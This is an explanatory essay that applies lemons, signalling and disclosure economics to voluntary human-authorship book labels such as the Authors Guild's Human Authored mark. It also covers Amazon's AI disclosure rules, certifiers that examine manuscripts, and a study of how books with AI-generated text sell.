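# Whether voluntary human-authorship labels are fair to readers who cannot check them

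## What a human label tells a reader

A human label is any mark or statement telling readers that a person, not an AI system, wrote a work. It may be a logo on the back cover, a line on the copyright page or a sentence in a shop's online listing. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, licenses one such mark for books. Other authors state that AI helped them. In most places both kinds of statement are voluntary. A reader cannot tell from a book's wording whether such a statement is honest, or whether an author who says nothing used AI.

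A reader in a bookshop is choosing between two histories of the same shipwreck. They cost the same and look about equally good, but only one has "written by a human" on the cover. She would like one that a person wrote, but she can't tell from the covers whether either of them is. A person may have written the labelled history, or someone may have generated it in an afternoon and added the label. The unlabelled one may be generated too, or its author may have spent three years on it and never heard of the label.

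Someone buying a history book may want to know that a person did the archival research, or may simply want to spend ten hours reading another person's thoughts. *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026), an essay on readers who refuse to read text that looks machine-made, describes a contract in which the author's effort earns the reader's attention. Many readers do not mind how a book was written, and a generated history could be accurate and well told. The fairness question concerns readers who do mind, and who choose or pay for a book because of its label.

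### The terms

AI-generated text is wording that an AI system produced and that stays in the published work, even if a person later edited it. "AI-assisted" is a broader term for a work in which a person used AI for some part of the job, such as spelling, research or drafting. An AI-assisted work can therefore contain no AI-generated text, as when a historian asks a chatbot for a reading list and then writes every sentence alone. Labelling schemes differ in which uses of AI they allow, so the same book could qualify for one label and fail another.

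A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much AI went into a work. In *Unspectacular Feed*, a study of AI labels on social media images, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a maker of finance graphics who used AI to stretch magazine pictures to fit a layout. This person had not disclosed the edits because they seemed minor, and feared that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. A novelist who used a chatbot to tidy forty sentences has much the same problem.

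Disclosure means a statement by the author or publisher about whether and how they used AI. Self-certification means granting a label on the author's signed word, without examining the work. Provenance is a record of how someone made a work, kept or attached so that a person other than the author can examine it. Examples include dated drafts and the version history that a word processor stores. Furze reports that some students now keep version histories of everything they write, in case a teacher accuses them of using AI. A cheat could fake a set of drafts, but that takes more work than signing a form.

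### What a false label saves

Suppose a book runs to 80,000 words and its author averages 250 finished words an hour, including research and revision. The book takes 320 hours, though a slow writer of history will need several times as many. Someone who prompts an AI system for a book of the same length, skims the result and fixes the worst of it might need five hours. Both then apply for a human label, and they fill in the same form and pay the same fee, if there is one.

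Honest and dishonest authors therefore differ greatly in the time they spend making a book, and the label adds nothing to that difference. An honest author spends 320 hours on a labelled book and a dishonest one spends five, but both pay the same fee. Both also receive any extra money or attention that readers are willing to give to human work.

False labels on short texts mostly tempt people who publish a great many of them. A 150-word product review takes perhaps ten minutes to write and one to generate, so generating it and labeling it human-written saves nine minutes. Someone posting a single review has little reason to bother, but over a thousand reviews the saving is 150 hours, about half the work of writing a book.

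### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, studied this kind of problem in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In his example, used-car buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so both sell at one price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

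Akerlof's example shows that this can stop trade entirely. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. That average is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so buyers refuse to buy at any price.

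In the bookshop, "quality" means only that a person wrote the book. If readers would pay more for human work but cannot identify it, they will pay a price based on the average book, and the author who spent 320 hours will earn no more per copy than the one who spent five. Some human authors will give up or write less. Akerlof counts this as part of the cost of dishonesty, which falls on cheated buyers and also on everyone who would have dealt with the honest sellers who left.

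The book trade is unlikely to empty out like Akerlof's used-car market, because people write for reasons other than money and readers return to authors they already know. Akerlof chose cars as a concrete, easy-to-follow example, not a realistic one. The pressure on the book trade is still in the same direction, and Akerlof's remedies of guarantees, brand names and licences still apply. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can retaliate by not buying again, but they first have to find out that they have a reason to be disappointed.

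A reader generally does not learn whether a human wrote a book, even after reading it. Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of goods that a buyer can judge by inspecting them before buying, and wine as one that the buyer judges by drinking it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may not know even after using them. Their typical example was repair work. Many foods also have qualities that buyers can't judge by eating them. An egg from a caged hen, for example, tastes much like any other. *Credence attributes*, a paper from Consumer Affairs Victoria, an Australian state's consumer agency, lists organic and free-range produce among the claims that shoppers have trouble checking.

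Human authorship belongs in the same class. After finishing the shipwreck history, our reader can tell that it bored her or that it gave the wrong year for the launch, but not whether a human wrote it. If the label was false, she never finds out, so she doesn't complain and may well buy the same author's next book.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out when markets for credence goods work. Among other conditions, either the customer must be able to verify what kind of service she got, or the law must make the seller liable for supplying an inadequate one. Where she can verify nothing, the seller's most profitable fraud is to do the cheap job and charge for the expensive one. This describes a false human label very well, although the experts in the paper also diagnose what the customer needs, which authors don't do. The paper suggests asking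 a car mechanic for the old part, so that you can see that he replaced it. For a book, the closest equivalent is asking to see the author's drafts.

### Signals that both sides can afford

A seller of good work might hope to stand out by sending a signal. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that this works only if the signal is harder or more expensive for less productive job applicants to send than for more productive ones. Otherwise, applicants facing the same reward will all invest in the signal in the same way, and employers will learn nothing from it.

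Spence's example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group one half, because the second group finds studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. A worker from the first group who studies up to the threshold nets 2 − *y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying if *y* is above 1. A worker from the second group nets 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 if *y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example doesn't make them more productive.

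If both groups pay the same price of 1 per unit, the first group stays away only if the threshold is above 1, and the second enrols only if it is below 1, so no threshold separates them. A human label with a flat fee has the same problem. If the label brings in more than the fee, honest and dishonest authors both profit from it. Raising the fee does not help, because it rises for both, and a high fee may first drive off the honest author, who has already spent 320 hours.

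What could help is a cost that falls only on liars. Say the label adds $500 to a book's earnings, the fee is $10, and an author caught lying loses $5,000 in refunds, penalties and lost sales. Lying stops paying once the chance of getting caught passes 490 in 5,000, or about one in ten. If the chance is only one in a hundred, the loss has to reach $49,000 before it deters anybody who is merely counting money. (The figures are invented. The trade-off between the size of the penalty and the odds of detection does not depend on them.)

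Spence includes psychic costs among the costs of a signal, and most people dislike signing a false statement. That dislike is probably the main reason a self-certified label carries any information, but it is a weak safeguard, because one person without the scruple can publish fifty books. In *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, Streb and Torrens (2012) modelled markets in which some sellers mean what they say, and found that their presence does not by itself make trade more likely. The model also needs what they call a traceability condition, which prevents arbitrage.

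Reputation can also make the label better evidence. Spence's model deals with people who enter a market too seldom to build a reputation for reliability. A novelist with twenty books has a reputation to lose, so the label is better evidence on her cover than on a book published under a pen name registered last week. LeeYouk draws a related distinction from signalling theory. A self-declared label is a "conventional" signal, which is only as reliable as the social enforcement behind it, while a "handicap" signal carries a cost that can leave deceivers worse off.

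### Why silence does not give an author away

According to a well-known argument, buyers need little protection of this kind because they can draw conclusions from what a seller leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the full number.

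Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to show. The buyer treats any withheld fact as bad news, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

If the same reasoning applies to books, voluntary labels seem fair enough. Human authors would all use the label, readers would take a missing label as a sign of AI use, and a law requiring anyone to disclose AI use would add little. Grossman distinguishes laws that compel disclosure from laws that forbid lying, and in the apple market a law against lying is enough.

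However, the argument works only if every statement is true, as Grossman and Milgrom both say. Grossman considers only claims that a third party can check cheaply after the sale, such as the number of apples in a box. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no patient can verify. Milgrom's salesman may conceal facts but "cannot misreport them", perhaps because of a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law. Such a law does little against a false human label if nobody can prove the label false. If sellers can lie safely, even the owner of an empty box will write "100 apples" on it, and buyers can learn nothing from the number on a box. Grossman says that if a seller could guarantee a claim but does not, buyers should act as if the seller had said nothing. A reader who followed that rule would ignore any human label that came without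 a guarantee she could enforce.

Readers also cannot infer from a missing label that AI wrote a book. In the apple market, every seller can print a number for free, but an author may have no label because the publisher never joined a scheme, the fee seemed unreasonable, or the book came out in 1994. LeeYouk makes a similar point about labels for AI images, citing an audit of four social media platforms by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The auditors uploaded AI-made test items that carried standard signals of their origin, and only 61% received a label. A viewer who took a missing label as proof of human work would have been wrong about the other 39%.

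### A thousand books

A human label can be false, so it makes human authorship more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose people wrote 600 of 1,000 books, and the other 400 consist largely of AI-generated text. If half of the 600 carry the label, 300 labels are honest. If 10% of the other 400 carry it too, 40 are false. A labelled book then has an 88% chance of being human work (300 in 340), compared with 45% for an unlabelled one (300 in 660).

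So the label improves on the 60% chance she had before looking at the cover. How much it improves on that depends entirely on how many of the 400 carry a false label, as the table shows.

| Share of the 400 with a false label | Labelled books that are human | Unlabelled books that are human |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 43% |
| 10% | 88% | 45% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |

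If 50% of generated books carry the label, it is worthless to the reader, because human books carry it equally often and the chance that a labelled book is human stays at 60%. Above 50%, the label makes a human author less likely, and she would do better to choose an unlabelled book. In general, the odds that a labelled book is human are the odds before looking at the label (600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1) multiplied by how many times likelier a human book is to carry the label than a generated one. When 10% of generated books carry it, human books are five times likelier to do so (50% against 10%), so the odds are 7.5 to 1.

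Wider use of the label among honest authors makes it more reliable but harms those who don't use it. If 90% of the 600 use it and false labels stay at 10%, a labelled book is human 93% of the time. But only 60 of the 420 unlabelled books, or 14%, are then human, and the people who wrote those 60 look far more suspicious than before, though they have done nothing differently.

The reader in the bookshop knows none of these percentages, because counting the false labels would require finding them, which readers cannot do. Her situation may match the row where the label is right 88% of the time or the row where it is no better than a guess, and the two covers in front of her look the same in either case.

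### Three tests of fairness

A voluntary scheme can fail this reader in more than one way, and the failures need different remedies, so it helps to test for each one separately.

An author's statement to a shop or publisher helps a reader only if she sees it before she buys. It also has to make clear which uses of AI it excludes, since "no AI" could mean no generated sentences or not even a spellchecker. People who argue that readers should decide for themselves are assuming that readers have this information.

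How much a label tells a reader also depends on whether anyone can check it or penalize a false one. This need not be the reader. An auditor could ask for drafts, or a contract could set a penalty that someone actually enforces. As in the $5,000 example, the strength of the deterrent depends on how the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, compares with what the label earns.

Finally, fairness depends on who is harmed by a scheme's errors, since every scheme will make some. When a false label goes undetected, the reader pays for a human-written book she did not get, and honest authors lose a sale to a cheaper rival. When a reader or checker wrongly doubts a human-written book, its author is harmed and may be unable to prove that she wrote it. Stricter checking will usually reduce the first kind of error but can increase the second, so a scheme that protects readers well may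 still harm people who wrote every word themselves.

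## The Human Authored mark on books

If a writers' organisation licensed the label on the shipwreck history, it is probably a circle made of the words "Human Authored" around a small human figure. The Authors Guild owns this mark in the United States, and writers' organisations in Britain and Canada run their own versions. All three schemes rely on self-certification.

### How an author gets the mark

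An American author first opens an account with the Guild. Non-members prove who they are through Veriff, a company that checks identities online, and pay $10 for each title. Members pay nothing, and they skip the identity check because the Guild verified them when they joined. For each book, the author signs a licence agreement containing a warranty (a promise with legal consequences) that one or more people wrote the text. The Guild issues a logo and a registration number, and lists the book in a public database. Anyone registering more than ten titles in a year needs special permission.

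The Authors Guild does not examine the text. It explains in its *Human Authored FAQ* that it knows of no truly reliable way to test a work for AI-generated material.

Our reader can search the database by title, author or registration number. A listing confirms only that someone signed the promise, although the Guild's *Human Authored Certification* page describes the database as a place "where anyone can verify a book's human origins". If a book carries the logo but isn't listed, someone may be using the logo without a licence. A reader who finds the book listed learns little more than she already knew from the logo.

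A cheat could also avoid the scheme altogether by printing the words "Human Authored" in plain type without signing anything, although a false claim might still break consumer law. The Guild acknowledged in an earlier version of the FAQ that the words by themselves cannot be protected as a certification mark; the protected parts are the circular logo and the figure inside it.

### From one country to three

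The Guild launched the mark in January 2025 for members only. It argued in its launch statement that readers have a right to know whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. In March 2026 it opened the scheme to all authors with books published in the United States and announced that publishers could soon buy certifications in bulk. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to figures from the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, in Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books…*.

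The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, launched its scheme at the London Book Fair that same month. Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026), written for the society, reports that over 1,400 authors had joined by September and registered more than 2,000 books. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November. Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels to almost 3,000 members* (2026) reports that close to a hundred of the union's almost 3,000 members had registered by the morning after the launch.

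The three schemes differ in whom they admit and in how much planning they let an AI system do.

| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can register | Any author of a book published there | Society of Authors members | Writers' Union members |
| Which books | Any year, co-authored books included | Published since 2020 | Published since 2020, one author only |
| Brainstorming with AI | Only at a "very high level" | Allowed | Allowed |
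| Latest count | 5,000 titles (March 2026) | Over 2,000 titles (September 2026) | Close to 100 authors (November 2026) |

### What the author promises

The American definition allows a "de minimis", or trifling, amount of AI-generated text. An author may use a spelling or grammar checker that corrects single words, but not an AI system that rewrites whole sentences if more than a trifling amount of its wording stays in the book. The author may also use AI for the title, table of contents and index, but may not put the mark on an AI-generated cover. In the earlier FAQ, the Guild's rule of thumb for heavier editing was to ask whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author.

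The use of AI for planning has caused more trouble. The March 2026 terms let authors use AI for any purpose except generating text, including research, brainstorming and outlining. Literary Hub's writer found these exceptions "a little disappointing", and some authors complained to the Authors Guild. In its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, the Guild conceded that "brainstorming" and "outlining" could cover detailed work that replaces human creativity, and it removed both words from the definition.

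The current FAQ permits outlining and brainstorming with AI only at a very high level. Using AI to develop characters and plot falls "outside of the spirit" of the mark, even if the author writes every word. But the revised definition still refers only to text, so an author who gets her plot from a chatbot has clearly gone against the Guild's guidance but may not have broken the promise she signed.

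The other two schemes are looser. The British one permits AI for "assistive purposes" that include brainstorming and research, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. Waring (2026) objected in a student newspaper article, *Should we label books as written by humans?*, that British authors can use AI to plan a novel and come up with its ideas. Canadian authors can too, since the Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* lists outlining as an acceptable use.

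Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a plot, receives forty scene summaries and a page about each character, and then writes all 90,000 words herself. In Britain or Canada she can apparently register the novel within the rules, and in the United States she could at least argue that she kept her promise.

A retired ship's engineer spends four years in archives and writes an 80,000-word history in his second language. He has an AI system rewrite 400 clumsy sentences. At twenty words each, they come to 8,000 words, a tenth of the book, so he can't use the American mark and probably wouldn't qualify under the other two schemes either.

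A reader who finds both books on a table could easily conclude that a person thought up the novel's story and that a machine wrote the history. She would be wrong about both, although neither author has lied to her. If she wants a book whose research or story came from a person, the mark would lead her towards the wrong one. The rules that would explain this are on a website rather than on the cover with the logo.

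### Friedman and Rasenberger

Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business and belongs to the Guild, wrote in March 2026 that certification "without some kind of independent verification is not meaningful". She worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors who are not entirely honest about their AI use. After talking to small presses that check manuscripts with Pangram, an AI detector, she offered what she calls a hunch that 25 to 50% of books, nonfiction in particular, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. The mark may permit some of that AI use.

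Friedman published Rasenberger's long reply in full. Rasenberger wrote that most authors are honest and few would risk "liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars" to get a certificate by fraud. An author who knowingly registers AI-generated text breaches a contract, infringes a trademark and probably commits consumer fraud. She argued that much of the economy also relies on legally enforceable promises. In its FAQ, the Guild makes a similar point about book deals, in which authors warrant that their work is original and publishers do not verify this before signing.

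This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a signed promise is worth nothing, but the comparison with book deals ignores how broken promises are discovered. If an author plagiarises a chapter, its original writer may recognise it and compare the two texts. With AI-generated text, there is usually no such person to notice. Rasenberger also compares the mark with labels such as "gluten free", but a laboratory can test bread for gluten.

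Publishers that rely on authors' promises also have trouble checking them. Coach House Books, a Canadian publisher, asks authors to affirm in their contracts that a book contains no AI-generated material. Its editorial director, Alana Wilcox, says that "there is no reliable way to police this" in BNN Bloomberg's *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI* (2026).

Legal liability also does nothing about honest mistakes. One commenter on Friedman's article imagined an author trying to work out whether AI had ever rewritten a paragraph in the third draft of a manuscript several years old, or whether the first editor had used it. That author could sign in good faith and be wrong. Rasenberger describes liability for authors who *know* that their book contains AI-generated text, so the threat of liability would not make this author's label any more accurate.

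### The mark as a promise

John Degen, who helped launch the Canadian scheme, defends the mark in The Book (and Bird) Room's *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026). He recalls being asked early on how the union would verify that authors use the label honestly. He answers that his own declaration is "not about proof. It's about a promise." Degen registered his mystery novel *Seldom Seen Road* under the British scheme. He has years of drafts to support his declaration but no interest in a contest to prove that he is human. He gives readers his word and invites those who trust it to enjoy the book.

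Friedman's objection largely does not apply to this, since nobody expects an examiner to certify a promise. It also seems an honest account of what the schemes can deliver. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Writers' Union of Canada tells members that it cannot advise them on whether a work qualifies, and that authors must judge this from their knowledge of their own process.

But someone who has read Degen's essay, or met him at a book fair, has some reason to believe his promise. Our reader knows nothing about either of the shipwreck historians, and the logo looks the same whoever signed for it. The organisations also describe the logo in stronger terms than Degen does. The Guild calls it a certification, and the Canadian union calls it "a clear, trustworthy marker". A shopper could reasonably take either phrase to mean that somebody had checked the author's claim.

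### When a lie would pay

Rasenberger's argument about liability can also be tested with the arithmetic of the earlier $5,000 penalty. To deter an author who cares only about money, the chance of getting caught must be greater than the gain divided by the loss.

Suppose the mark adds $500 to a book's earnings and a caught liar loses $100,000. The chance then has to be above 0.5%, or one in 200. That sounds easy to achieve, and if the loss really were that large, the Guild could deter most people while catching hardly anybody. The table shows how the required chance changes with the gain and the loss. The $2,000 row stands for a self-published author who receives a warning letter and has the book taken off sale. (These amounts are illustrations.)

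| Loss if caught | Chance needed for a $500 gain | Chance needed for a $5,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 25% | No chance is high enough |
| $100,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| $300,000 | 0.17% | 1.7% |

The threat therefore deters lying only if the Guild is likely enough to impose the large loss. For an author to pay $100,000, somebody must first suspect the book, and the Guild must then decide to pursue the case, prove it and collect the money. If, for example, the chances of these four steps are 10%, 50%, 10% and 20%, the chance of all four happening is 0.1%. The expected loss is then $100, so lying to gain $500 pays. If the chance of proving the case were 60%, the expected loss would be $600 and lying would no longer pay.

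A lawsuit would also cost at least six figures, according to Rasenberger, who says the Guild has no "litigation war chest". The Guild plans to save what remains of the fees after its out-of-pocket costs. Checking a non-member's identity costs about $2, which leaves at most $8 from a first $10 registration. A $100,000 lawsuit would use up what is left from 12,500 of these registrations, even if the staff and the website cost nothing.

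The Guild says it also has cheaper remedies. It can send letters demanding that someone stop using the mark, and ask retailers to take a book down. It has a reason to act, because it could lose the trademark if it never enforces it. Still, a self-published author who expects a letter and a missing listing is in the $2,000 row, and would be deterred only if they thought the Guild catches at least one liar in four.

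Large losses are more plausible for an author with a publisher. The Guild warns in its updated AI guidance that undisclosed AI-generated text may also breach the warranties in a book contract. An author who breaches them might have to repay an advance and struggle to sell another book. So liability is probably a stronger deterrent for authors whose names already gave readers some reason to trust them.

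As of early December 2026, there seem to have been no public reports of the Guild suing a licensed author or revoking a mark. This could mean that nearly all the authors are honest, that the Guild is failing to catch the ones who aren't, or that it has settled a few cases by letter. The American figures average fewer than two titles per author, which gives no sign of mass registration by people who generate books in bulk. The identity check and the limit of ten titles a year probably help prevent this, since a cheat with fifty books would need either five years or five identities to register them all.

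### How a false promise might come to light

The Guild says it will monitor use of the mark, and it asks authors and readers to report misuse. Readers can report a logo that isn't in the database, but they will struggle to identify a false promise because they have only the finished text. AI detectors also have only the text, and the Guild does not yet trust them enough to vet books with them. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* argues that publishers should never cancel a contract on a detector's result alone. The Guild would presumably want better evidence before suing one of its own licensees.

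Better evidence usually comes from records of how a text was written. In October 2026 the Montreal publisher Les Éditions du Boréal cut ties with the novelist Thélyson Orélien. According to BNN Bloomberg, the publisher said that metadata (information that a file stores about its own history) from some documents contained evidence of AI use during the writing of his debut novel. The publisher did not specify which metadata. Orélien had earlier denied using AI to write the book, saying that he had used it only for research. The accusations had begun on social media, but the publisher based its case on the documents. The Guild does not ask for any such documents when an author registers a book.

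An accusation without proof can also do damage, but it discourages lying only if it hurts liars more than other people. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *WIRED* article, cites the novelist Andrea Bartz, who points out that anyone can accuse anyone of using AI. If readers shun every accused author, an honest author who signs truthfully still faces much of the same risk as a liar.

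An author's temptation to fake the mark depends on how much they could gain as well as on the risk of getting caught. Friedman knows of no studies showing that certified books have a higher market value. If the mark doesn't increase sales, authors can't make money by faking it, but honest authors don't earn anything from it either. If readers came to value it at $5,000 a book, the table shows that the chance of getting caught would have to be ten times higher to deter the same author. More authors would then be tempted to cheat while more readers were relying on the mark.

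### Certifiers that examine something

Verify My Writing, a paid service that Friedman describes, runs a text through Pangram, gives it a "human score" from 0 to 100, and awards a seal for 95 or more. Getting past the software is harder than signing a form, but a cheat might manage it by rewording a passage and trying again. The service also checks only the wording, so it could pass the novel with the chatbot's plot and refuse the engineer's history.

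Books by People, a British company, examines how a book was created. When it started in October 2025, it certified whole publishers after evaluating sample titles and reviewing how their editors worked. Its co-founder Esme Dennys told Publishers Weekly that the company had rejected detection software as too easy to fool and too prone to mistakes. According to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, the company now reviews each title, considering the manuscript's history, accounts of how the author created the book, and what it calls signature analysis.

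This comes closer to what Spence's model requires, a signal that is harder for dishonest people to send than for honest ones. An author who spent 320 hours on a book probably has old drafts already, while someone who generated it in five hours has to invent them. It is hard to guess how many invented drafts would pass a review that the company describes as "short".

Several new tools, including Workings and Human Ink, can record an author's typing and revisions, in some cases with timestamps that make later tampering easier to spot. Max Spero, chief executive of Pangram, which sells a competing kind of check, objects that people can type out AI-generated text. At sixty words a minute, copying an 80,000-word book takes about 22 hours. That would cost someone who values their time at $25 an hour around $555, enough to wipe out the $500 gain. But Spero also notes that a program can do the typing.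 The tools can also fail honest authors, many of whom move between documents or dictate notes into a phone, because one piece of software will struggle to capture all of that.

An examination is also less useful to readers if the standard is loose. Authortegrity, a certifier, was still in the planning stage when Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* described it. It planned to analyse each text with AI and then have a person verify the result, which is more checking than the Guild does. But it proposed to call a work "human-authored" if at least 50% of the content was human-created, so a book could have passed with half its text from a chatbot, which few readers would guess from the label.

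### Books without the mark

Each of these schemes leaves most human-written books unmarked. Graham Edwards, a novelist who signed up in Britain, can put the logo only on his recent books because the scheme excludes anything published before 2020. In Edwards (2026), *Proud to be a Human Author*, he worries that some people will assume AI wrote his older ones. He quotes an assurance from the scheme's list of frequently asked questions that it "does not imply" this about unregistered books. That is the right answer, but a shopper looking at one of his older novels is unlikely to see it.

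Other authors have no way to register. Two Canadians who write a book together cannot use the Canadian scheme, however little they used a computer. British authors must join the Society of Authors to register, although the society hopes to admit non-members later. Friedman quotes an author who asked whether libraries would have to mark every book on their shelves.

A missing mark is very weak evidence that a book was not written by a human, because the latest counts total only a few thousand marked titles. The evidence would be stronger if most eligible authors joined, and human authors who had not joined would then look more suspicious, as in the example of the thousand books. The organisations are recruiting authors in the hope of such growth.

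The organizations behind these marks would prefer a different system. The Guild agrees in its FAQ that books with significant AI-generated text are the ones that should carry a label, and it has campaigned since 2023 for laws requiring this. Rasenberger says the Guild offers the mark in the meantime because Congress has not acted and because Amazon asks authors to disclose AI-generated content but does not show readers the answers. The Society of Authors called its own scheme "an important sticking plaster" in a *Guardian* editorial that Currier (2026) reproduces.

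Labelling AI-generated books would put the work on the people who use AI, and Edwards would not have to account for novels he wrote before 2020. It would still need enforcement, because an author willing to sign a false warranty would presumably be just as willing to leave off an AI label.

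## Amazon's Kindle store, where authors disclose to the shop and not to readers

Amazon already collects much of the information that a label on AI-generated books would need. Since September 2023 it has required everyone who uses Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service, to declare AI-generated content (The Bookseller, *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*). Shoppers can see a Kindle novel's price, star rating and sales rank, but not what the author told Amazon about AI.

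### What authors must declare

Amazon's *Content Guidelines* define text, images and translations as AI-generated if an AI tool created them, even if the author then edited them heavily. Authors must declare this content to Amazon whenever they publish a new book or republish an edited one. Content counts as AI-assisted if the author created it and used AI to edit, refine or check it, or took ideas from AI and then did the writing. Authors don't have to declare AI-assisted content.

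Amazon draws the line in a different place from the American Human Authored mark. The retired engineer who had an AI system rewrite 400 of his sentences can't use the mark, but he could reasonably disclose nothing to Amazon, because he wrote the history himself and used AI to refine it. A novelist who wrote every word herself but used AI for the cover picture has to declare it. If Amazon told shoppers that a book "contains AI-generated content", her novel would get the same warning as a book generated entirely by AI.

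Amazon says it enforces its guidelines with software and human reviewers, and that it may ask for more information before selling a book. It can reject or remove a book that breaks the rules, and the publisher can appeal. An author who makes a false declaration could therefore lose the listing. But Amazon does not explain in the guidelines how it would recognise a false declaration, and it seems to have published no figures on how many authors declare AI use or how many it has caught lying.

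Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the live page with 94 archived copies and found the same wording throughout, although a newsletter for self-published authors claimed in November 2026 that Amazon had tightened its AI rules during the year. Two papers on Amazon's book market, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) and *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), report that buyers don't see the AI disclosures that authors make to Amazon. Nothing in the current guidelines suggests that Amazon plans to show them.

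Since 21 September, Amazon has let authors publish at most two new titles per format per week, down from ten (Holloway, 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*). Holloway attributes the lower limit to the large number of AI-generated titles, although Amazon's announcement didn't mention AI. The limit still allows 104 books per format per year, and shoppers learn nothing from it about any particular book.

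Showing readers the answers would not be technically difficult. MyBibliotheca's *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) describes how one small book site does it. Authors who used AI tick a box and choose from a list that includes cover art, writing, editing and translation. Readers see "AI disclosed" on the cover and can look up which uses the author ticked, so they can tell an AI cover from an AI novel. The site also warns on the book's page that nobody has verified the answer.

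The harder problem is that if Amazon published authors' answers, some who now answer honestly would have a reason to lie. An author who tells Amazon that AI wrote her novel currently loses no readers, because they never find out. Coral Hart, a romance novelist who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, already advises other authors not to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Amazon would probably have to check more answers once it began showing them to readers.

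### How the books sell

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, measured how books with AI text sell when readers are not told about it. They took a random sample of the self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and thrillers, published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles with practically no sales. This left 14,419 ebooks with usable records, none of which had a label telling readers whether the text was AI-generated. They got the full texts by emailing authors, borrowing from libraries and buying copies. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026.

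The researchers ran every chapter through Pangram, an AI detector that labels text passage by passage. They scored each book by the percentage of passages that Pangram did not label as human-written. They called the AI text "substantial" if the score was above 25%, and "light" if it was above zero but no higher than 25%.

| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
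|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These sales cover each book's pre-orders and roughly its first three months, so older books don't gain from having been on sale longer. On average, a book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as a book with none. The pattern does not depend on the 25% threshold, since books scoring above 50% made up 15% of titles but 7.9% of sales.

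The table covers the whole period, and the market changed a great deal during it. Books with substantial AI text had almost no sales in early 2023, but by the second quarter of 2026 they made up about 20% of both sales and titles in the sample. These equal shares don't show that they sell as well as other books of the same age, because they were newer on average and books tend to sell best soon after they come out.

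Some of them sold very well. The 15 that earned the most each took in at least $220,000 in their first year, and the top one made $643,000 from 80,431 sales, before Amazon's cut. Among the 25 sampled books with the best Amazon sales rank in each genre, the share with any detected AI text rose from almost none in early 2023 to roughly 40% by mid-2026. By then, 31% of the books newly entering the top 25 had substantial AI text. But of the 5% of books with the best early sales, 73% had no detected AI text and 10% had a substantial amount.

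Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of sampled books selling at least one copy per quarter rose to 19.2 times its starting level, but their combined revenue rose to only 8.9 times, so the average selling book in the sample earned less than half as much as before. These figures overstate the crowding because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The first quarter includes only new books, while the last includes more than three years of releases. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the sampled catalogue would have grown 13-fold.

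The researchers also made a fairer comparison, between the launch periods of books released in 2023 and 2025. Revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genre groups. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven, so weak AI books lowering the average do not fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. Revenue per selling book with no detected AI text rose 35% in that group.

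This fits the researchers' explanation that a mass of cheap books is taking sales and attention from human authors, but it does not show that non-disclosure caused the harm. Even if every AI-generated romance had carried a label, thousands more romances would still have competed for the same readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues speculate that non-disclosure may give AI-generated books an advantage, but say they lack the data to test this.

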